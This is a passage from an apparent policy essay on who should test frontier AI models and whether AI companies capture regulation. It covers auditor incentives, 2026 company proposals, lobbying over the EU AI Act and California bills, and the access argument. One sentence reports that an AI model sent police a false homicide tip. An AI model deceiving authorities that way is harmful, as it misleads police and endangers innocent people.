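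Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system. At the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. The plants they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful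 under the new one, so the difference was probably due to their incentives rather than their characters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. Gujarat's auditors also measured quantities that another engineer could remeasure the next week. AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks, so a second tester would find it harder to prove that the first had been lenient.

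### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A company can also influence a test by supplying the people who run it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work for new aircraft, partly because it has too few engineers of its own. The manufacturer pays these employees while they act on the FAA's behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. Boeing considered such a delay potentially catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who performed duties for the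 FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents with such duties said they had felt undue pressure.

The crashes show that an engineer can hold a regulator's authority and still be reluctant to give their employer bad news. But the FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes do not prove that delegation always fails.

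### Four proposals from the summer of 2026

AI companies proposed several kinds of outside testing in June and July 2026. The proposals followed an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order called for a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before release.

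The same day, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. On June 10, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal agency able to block dangerous models, and Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. On July 1, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum in a newspaper article, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

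In the table, CAISI stands for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the US Commerce Department that already tests some models under agreements with their developers.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs it | Who sets the line | When testing becomes compulsory | What it could cost the proposer's firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Taxpayers for CAISI's tests; developers for their own annual audits | CAISI's director, under a cabinet-level official | Lawmakers and CAISI; no figure proposed | When CAISI has enough staff and expertise | Audits and published test findings, but no blocked releases |
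| Amodei's agency | Developers, unless the government arranges public or pooled funding | A federal agency, which oversees outside evaluators | Congress, with a yearly review by the agency | Within six months of the law's enactment | Fines scaled to global revenue, and possibly blocked releases |
| Altman's forum | His outline names no funder | Government representatives, independent experts and others | The forum | Never by law, but access to the technology depends on following the rules | Sales to countries and companies that stay out |
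| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the industry | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The body, using test scores | After a voluntary period of no fixed length | Fees, a wait of up to 30 days and, later, possible exclusion from the US market |

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but not to have the power to approve or block a release. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

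Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that the deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies on salaries. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of granting automatic permission to release.

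The deadline does guard against the opposite problem, in which an underfunded agency bans models by never finishing its tests. Khan's extension would deal with both, and OpenAI would lose little by accepting it unless it expected CAISI to often be late.

OpenAI also recommended a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent firm. Each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Khan adds that the auditor would check whether the company had followed its own safety framework, not whether its public reports left out something important. She counts only about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to do the assessments themselves.

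OpenAI asked CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Developers would also supply many of the measurements. Khan's most important criticism is that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence could outlast the statute. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over the text.

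The blueprint would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework was "in place". Khan fears a period with neither state nor federal protection, because a framework can be in place on paper years before CAISI is able to test anything. In July OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* defended the federal approach, arguing that no state can match the national government's expertise, resources and access. That is a good argument for federal testing, but it does not explain why the tester should have no power to stop a release.

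Mowshowitz was less critical. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he wrote that the document far exceeded his expectations, though he said the details of implementation would matter.

### Amodei's agency

Amodei modeled his plan on the FAA, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the plan as an agency that could block AI models from the agency's first day. Anthropic was more cautious in the framework itself, writing that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models. It listed several options and said that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach.

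One of those options would limit the agency to acting on specific violations instead of its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could act if the developer's assessment or an outside evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. But the developer would normally choose the evaluator, so an evaluator whose finding could trigger a ban might depend on the developer for work. The agency could still step in if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access.

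Anthropic recognized this danger, which it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high, and that an industry fund could pay them. These measures are close to the changes that worked in Gujarat. However, Anthropic presented them as options for lawmakers, while it proposed requiring developers to engage an evaluator. If Congress passed only that requirement, it would reproduce much of Gujarat's old system.

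The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic is well above those financial thresholds. But its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), already provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them, so a law requiring both would create more new work for a rival that did neither. The power to block a model and the fines tied to global revenue are stronger evidence that the proposal goes against Anthropic's own interest, because its existing practices would not exempt it from either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) nevertheless predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

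### Altman's forum

Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze the abilities and risks of AI models, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. He had raised the idea with heads of government at a G7 lunch on June 17, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

Anyone who refused the rules would lose access to the most advanced models. Developers can cut off access to closed models but not to open-weight ones. OpenAI would lose sales to anyone outside the forum, but if its main competitors were members, they would lose the same customers, so the rule would not put OpenAI at a disadvantage against them.

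Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the executives' offer if governments and civil society helped set the standards and the standards were enforceable. Altman's outline includes government representatives, but it leaves open whether they could outvote the companies.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises US brokerages under the oversight of a federal agency. A contributor to Lawfare had already proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google had adopted a version of the idea in June.

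Under Hassabis's plan, frontier developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. At first, this would involve little more than the executive order called for. Once the review process proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the process was reliable, and he did not rule out company seats on the board.

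He wanted the industry to provide most of the money because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* objects that this would give the companies a say in how much obstruction the regulator could afford. It notes that FINRA had $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from member firms. Depending on those fees is a serious conflict of interest, but industry funding is attractive because it can raise far more money. FINRA's revenue was about 16 times the funding that the draft House bill implied for CAISI.

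FINRA's record somewhat supports the objection. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University, read all its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered offering of securities. He concluded that self-regulation of investment bankers had failed. A low count could also mean that few bankers broke the rules or that other authorities dealt with those who did, so the count is less conclusive than the measurements in Gujarat.

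The Gujarat experiment is not evidence against all industry funding. Its central fund stopped plants from rewarding lenient auditors, and compulsory fees could do the same for AI if no company could choose its examiner or withhold payment. Companies could still lobby together for a smaller budget or easier tests. A body with five main funders would also find it much harder to offend one of them than FINRA does, since FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms.

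The companies would also help write the first tests. Hassabis said that the body should "eventually" create its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Tech Trenches calls for such tests from the first day, public funding, and a legally defined procedure for updating the threshold. To address the shortage of experts, it proposes hiring engineers away from the companies at competitive pay, and its author admits that he would take such a job.

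### Smaller developers and the companies' answers

Khan calls OpenAI's audits and tests a "tollbooth" for startups as they reach the frontier. When Mistral had about 20 people, its co-founder Cédric O made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, warning that a heavy enough burden could kill the company.

Cohere's objection to compute thresholds would not apply to Hassabis's plan, which would use test scores instead. But his plan would cover an efficient startup as soon as its model scored well, while Anthropic's would exempt that startup until its revenue or research spending became very large.

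All the companies answer that they want to regulate only the most advanced developers. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and describes frontier status as a mark of prestige open to anyone. OpenAI said a law should not lock in today's industry structure. Only Anthropic gave figures that a small company could compare with its own accounts. Khan's criticism of OpenAI on this point is fair, because without a threshold or a cost estimate, nobody can tell whether startups would be protected.

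Open-weight developers have a further problem because they cannot restrict copies of a model that people have already downloaded. They could submit a model for review before publishing it, but Hassabis also expects developers to help fix serious vulnerabilities after release, and the agency Anthropic proposed could order them to restrict a model already in use. Hassabis proposed giving open-source representatives seats on the board, which would let them raise the problem but would not solve it.

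### A standards body without a government

In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

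Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarized reports that the White House plan had stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that officials had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies had asked for oversight, and its absence was at least partly due to other people's decisions. Without it, no public authority could correct the companies if their tests were too easy.

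The planned body would set standards for outside testing and incident reports. It would also decide which auditors were qualified, so the companies would help choose who could inspect them. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first evaluations, though some people in the industry worried that they would have no part in writing standards that might later apply to them.

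Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, uses the history of finance to argue that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. His concern is reasonable, since public funding would make a tester independent of the companies but not of politicians. However, this concern supports protecting a public tester's independence more than it supports leaving the companies in charge.

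The government has withdrawn only partly. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that Trump had approved voluntary self-regulation, but that the White House later told AI companies that reporting security incidents was "not optional". The warning came after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

### What an outside reviewer might miss

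Even a tester that no company chooses or pays may depend on companies for information. A developer might report that its models pose little risk when its system for monitoring them is weak. An audit of the kind OpenAI recommended might miss that weakness, because the developer could still be following its own framework fully.

Anthropic's proposed law would give an evaluator a better chance of noticing, because the evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and ask questions about the safeguards. It would then publish its opinion of what the developer had removed from the public version and say whether it agreed with the developer about the level of risk.

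Even with the full report, the evaluator could still miss a danger that nobody tested for, or one whose warning signs the developer's monitors overlooked. To find these dangers, the evaluator would need enough time to run its own experiments. It would also have to repeat them for each major model, since a weak model's safety is a poor guide to a stronger model's.

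## Company influence in favor of weaker rules

Critics of licensing and compute thresholds fear that companies want rules too strict for their competitors to meet. Other critics fear that companies, with help from their researchers, keep AI rules weak, voluntary or aimed at distant dangers. Either outcome could be regulatory capture.

### What experts feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful, and the other said that barriers to entry matter little when a training run costs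 a billion dollars.

The interviewees also said which channels of influence mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence universities and think tanks that then influence policy, came up in 10, and companies' control over information about their own systems came up in 9.

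Company governance research can directly influence the policy agenda. Some experts worried that documents such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and that officials who accept a debate on those terms tend to lose.

Most interviewees nevertheless did not think US policy was already captured. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Their counts show which channels worried experts, but not how much influence companies had through each. The remark about unprofitable products is also out of date.

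### Looking for capture in news stories and public comments

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, sponsorship of research and officials' moves into industry jobs. It identifies 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The paper states that it does not measure how much capture occurs, and it does not examine whether any of the mechanisms changed a rule.

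The frequencies depend heavily on the choice of articles. The researchers drew 25 from a collection they had built while discussing capture and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article. Before they compared notes, they had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanisms in common for 35. They settled these differences by discussion.

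The study is more informative about the arguments against regulation. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Both are more consistent with the concern that companies seek weaker rules than with the concern that they seek stricter ones.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, using 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters cited theirs, but found no reliable difference.

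Those results count against the idea that companies use public comments to flood regulators with evidence. They are weaker evidence about AI developers in particular, because the business group included any company that commented. A company with good access to officials may also present its best evidence in a private briefing.

### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how technical safety work could keep rules voluntary even if the work is good. Their argument about AI evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, has four steps:

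1. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.
2. They describe the tests as rigorous, which makes the promises look reliable.
3. They describe the science of testing as young, so governments should support research before writing detailed laws.
4. The research gives the tests more authority, which strengthens the case for relying on the promises.

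OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risks were "nascent". In a 2024 letter about a California bill, Anthropic called the newness of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Yew and Judge find a similar effect in other technical work. In 2021 Google told the European Union that some privacy techniques would stop it from giving regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. Companies also used the good reputation of open-source software to seek exemptions for open models. Research on models that supervise other models can draw attention away from the people who label training data and make it harder to determine who is liable when something goes wrong.

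Yew and Judge describe how these techniques can help a company in a political debate. They do not show that any company developed the techniques for that purpose or that the techniques persuaded legislators, and they do not argue that any of the techniques fail.

A company can honestly believe both steps 2 and 3, although they appear to conflict. A test may be good enough to help a developer decide when to be careful but too unreliable for deciding who has broken the law. The important question is whether the company accepts binding rules as the science improves. Anthropic proposed compulsory outside evaluation in 2026, which suggests that its earlier argument was not simply an excuse for permanent delay, though the delay still benefited every developer while it lasted.

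Other critics think the technical approach to AI safety is too narrow. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that the label "AI safety" can make harmful systems look safe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that the product standards behind the EU's AI Act cover only part of what makes a system safe, and that industry is heavily overrepresented in the bodies that write them.

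Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published a similar criticism two years earlier in *Regulatory Markets*, written with Gillian Hadfield. They wrote that technical standard-setting was the wrong way to regulate discrimination, and they wanted governments to oversee the results of AI regulation, "not corporate managers, CEOs, and board members". This conflicts with the claim that company research always favors self-regulation. But a company can publish one thing and lobby for another, so any assessment needs to compare its research with its lobbying.

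### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

In June 2022, the same month that OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published their voluntary practices, three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. The employees were worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Perrigo (2023) obtained the official record of the meeting and a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to officials that September, and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

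OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company described its own safeguards as "industry-leading". It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work, and said a duty to label such content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to make safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

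The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. The company said it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

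OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but this does not prove that it caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar ones. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, warns that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The Commission's first draft in 2021 contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, so the law became stricter for OpenAI during the negotiations, though less strict than it might have been.

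The lobbying looks inconsistent with Sam Altman's call for licensing in May 2023 and with the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which had OpenAI employees among its authors and said that self-regulation would not be enough. Strictly speaking, the positions are compatible, because licensing in both cases was meant for more powerful future models. Someone who thinks that risk grows with ability could sincerely hold all of these views. Together, they also placed lighter rules on the models OpenAI was selling than on models that did not yet exist.

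Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the campaign group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safeguards, then refused to let them become a legal minimum. This criticism is somewhat unfair, because high-risk status would have required more than OpenAI was already doing.

Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply a model to a high-risk task, rather than on the company that built the model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a better reason to doubt this position than the companies' motives do. It mathematically models a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. In this model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. One plausible reason is that the developer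 can spend less on safety when it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that a rule aimed only at uses can fail even if businesses obey it.

### Two bills in California

California's SB 1047 was a better test of OpenAI's position because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which were closer to the future systems Altman had wanted to regulate. According to NDTV, developers would have needed the ability to shut down their systems, and would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe and give the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. The state could have sued developers that did not comply. The bill was milder than Altman's request in that it required no license.

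OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of August 21. It argued that the federal government should handle national security issues, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California. It also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House and its support for three federal bills. OpenAI described those bills as backing a federal safety institute, giving researchers access to AI resources and strengthening AI education, none of which would have required anything of developers.

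Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected in its letter to enforcement by state agencies and to a new state board but did not dispute the bill's requirements for developers.

Politicians and a business group also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had sent Wiener a critical letter two weeks earlier (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September,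 saying that it focused on the largest models without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

A preference for federal law is reasonable, but OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it doesn't fully explain the company's opposition to state regulation. If OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, its federal proposals should have stayed as strict as the licensing agency Altman wanted in 2023. But its 2026 blueprint for federal law gave the government no power to block a release. OpenAI had therefore weakened its federal proposals too, although it may have done so because it changed its mind about what an agency could do well.

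In July 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, including one that would greatly reduce the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, which weakened the bill. In August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, endorsed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter supporting it, so a company's lobbying does not reliably show what its researchers think.

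SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it. In August 2025, OpenAI asked the governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have reduced duplication and also let OpenAI meet California's requirements with commitments it was already making elsewhere.

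Anthropic did back a binding rule, but the rule required little change from the company because it had been publishing a safety framework since 2023. Some campaigners would hardly count such a law as a success. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that weak regulation is as bad as none and called for outright bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before release, limits on data collection and strong antitrust enforcement. Equating weak regulation with none goes too far, because a duty to report incidents gives officials evidence that they can use to justify stricter rules later.

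### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

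Those totals do not show what the companies asked for, and POGO notes that some favor more oversight. Campaign money supports both sides, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

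Campaign donations are better evidence of a company's priorities than a policy paper, because they cost more and can make enemies. Brockman's donations were personal, however, and researchers at OpenAI have no say in them. They do show that one of the company's leaders was paying to elect opponents of strict rules while the company was publishing proposals for federal oversight.

Spending on this scale does not guarantee influence. In November 2026, after the midterm elections, the news outlet Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

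### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their most advanced models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, criticized the warnings in an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She said people were talking about existential risk again "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her main example was military AI, which is already used to kill people. She argued that Silicon Valley was more comfortable turning the conversation toward unproven threats than discussing surveillance, hacking incidents or the environmental effects of data centers.

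Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause sets a company back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. Neither company addressed military uses, Shoker's main concern, in its answer.

Another reply is that people in these companies raised the danger before they had products to protect. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In January 2020, some months before OpenAI sold access to a model, Clark and Hadfield complained that AI regulation still depended largely on voluntary efforts.

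This history makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear of extinction to protect ChatGPT. They may still have had something to gain, since a young laboratory needs money and recruits, and saying that it is working on the most important problem in the world may help it attract both. A sincere belief can also become useful later. The warnings of 2026 came shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when a reputation for caution was valuable.

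Shoker's claim is partly about effects, which researchers can test without knowing anyone's motives. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. These participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, and people worried more about immediate harms whether or not they had seen the headlines. The experiments are good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time and may pass only one AI bill in a session.

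The companies' lobbying does not fit well with the claim that talk of catastrophe led lawmakers toward harmless rules. If that were true, developers should have welcomed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. In its letter, OpenAI even suggested that states work instead on hiring bias and deepfakes, which are present harms. Birhane and colleagues grouped the arguments against regulation in the 100 articles they studied under 11 headings, none of which was the risk of extinction. Companies that wanted weaker rules mostly talked about innovation, red tape and competition with other countries.

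A narrower version of the claim holds up. Company researchers may neglect subjects that embarrass their employers, whatever they say about extinction. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to generated text and images lets police and military uses go unnoticed, and that developers disown those uses when someone raises them. The remedy would be to study those uses, which would not require anyone to stop studying catastrophic risks.

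### Whether the charge can be refuted

Critics can accuse a company of shutting out competitors if it supports a strict rule, of endangering the public if it opposes the rule, and of trying to prevent a stricter rule if it supports a mild one. If every position confirms that companies act out of self-interest, the theory predicts nothing about their conduct, and nothing a company does could clear it of the charge.

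In some of the research, opposite findings could both count against the companies. Birhane and colleagues count both exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its risks as mechanisms of capture. Tran and colleagues candidly reported that businesses did not flood regulators with evidence, although the theory of information capture predicts that they would. But they also suggested that this light use of evidence conflicted with businesses' calls for evidence-based policy, and that those calls might be a tactic for delay.

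Both accusations can still be true of different companies, or of different parts of one law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms often promote standards that match their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. The same rule can therefore be weak for the company that proposed it but strict for those competitors. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the same strategy.

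That version of the theory can be tested because it predicts that a company will support rules no stricter than its current practice and oppose stricter ones. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits this prediction, but its 2026 proposal for an agency that could block the company's models does not, and neither does Altman's 2023 request for licensing.

A defender of the theory could reply that both requests carried little risk, because Congress was unlikely to grant them. This reply is fair if it leads to another prediction, that companies will favor strict rules when those rules are unlikely to be enacted soon and oppose them when they are close to becoming law. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2024 fits this prediction well. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 fits it less well. Anthropic had first helped to weaken the bill, but the version it supported still went beyond disclosure and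 was close to passing.

To make the charge that a company is self-serving testable, critics should write down what the company stands to gain or lose from a bill before the company announces a position. They would need the bill's text, the company's current practices and an estimate of costs for the company and its main rivals. It would then count against the charge if the company supported a bill that was likely to pass, required more than the company already did and cost it more than its competitors. So would spending money to get that bill passed, or refusing an exemption that only the company could use. If critics would still call such a company self-serving, no evidence could disprove their claim.

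## The defense from access and technical knowledge

A company with an obvious interest in a rule may also know things that the people writing the rule need to know. The main defense of company governance research, the access argument, starts from this point and has four steps:

1. Good rules depend on facts about unreleased models, training costs, incidents of misuse and how well safeguards work.
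2. Company staff have those facts.
3. Outsiders cannot get them in time.
4. Excluding company researchers would therefore make the rules worse.

Defenders often add that insiders can change how their own company behaves and can tell which rules would work in practice.

### What the defenders say

Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a short version of this defense in January 2024, during a week of meetings with lawmakers. He told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers, to generate information and pass it on". He said he was uneasy about how much more his company knew about AI than lawmakers did.

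Anthropic went further in March 2026, when it set up the Anthropic Institute under Clark. According to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026), the institute combines three research groups, which test the limits of AI models, study how people use them and track their effects on the economy. Anthropic wrote that the institute had "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The company had long argued that good safety research requires close contact with the most capable models, and in the institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) applied the same reasoning to research on security, the economy and society.

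When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he gave reasons for working both inside and outside the company. He wrote that his teams had started its external red teaming program and had driven its first several system cards. He thought OpenAI needed some people inside to push for good policy positions, but that some policy research was better done outside the industry. He expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, though he believed that enough was public to show that governments should act urgently.

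### Which facts a rule needs, and who has them

Evidence from older industries supports the first premise well. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, explain that a regulator has to find out how serious a harm is, what causes it, which remedies exist and what each would cost. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tires, for example, US safety officials had to work out how much of the problem came from heat, low pressure, the tires' design and the vehicles' design. The regulated companies are often the best source of this information.

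The access argument is strong for some rules and nearly irrelevant to others, because some rules take much less private information to write. Legislators can require chatbots to identify themselves as AI without knowing anything secret about a model, but they would need a great deal of private information to set a pass mark for a safety test.

The second premise is largely true of misuse. OpenAI had prepared for misleading political content and malware on its API, but it also found misuse it had not expected, including racist role-play and advertisements for dubious medical products. It had based its precautions on outside research as well as its own, so outsiders had probably not expected these uses either. More recently, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described scammers who often targeted American men in their forties in the medical professions by replying to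 their social media posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers.

A developer sees what its users type but often cannot see what happens next, such as whether a victim paid. Banks, hospitals, employers and the police have many of the facts about harm. Each developer also knows much more about its own models than about its competitors'.

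### How well outsiders did on energy use

Energy use provides a rare test of the third premise, because outsiders published estimates before companies published measurements.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021), written mostly by Google employees, corrected an outside estimate of the emissions from Google's automated search for a better language model design. The estimate was 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, 88 times the actual figure of 3.2 tons. Most of the error came from assuming that Google had run the search on full-size models, when it had used small stand-ins to save time and money. That assumption alone made the energy estimate nearly 19 times too high. Some journalists then compounded the error by reporting the emissions estimate for the whole search as the figure for training a single model.

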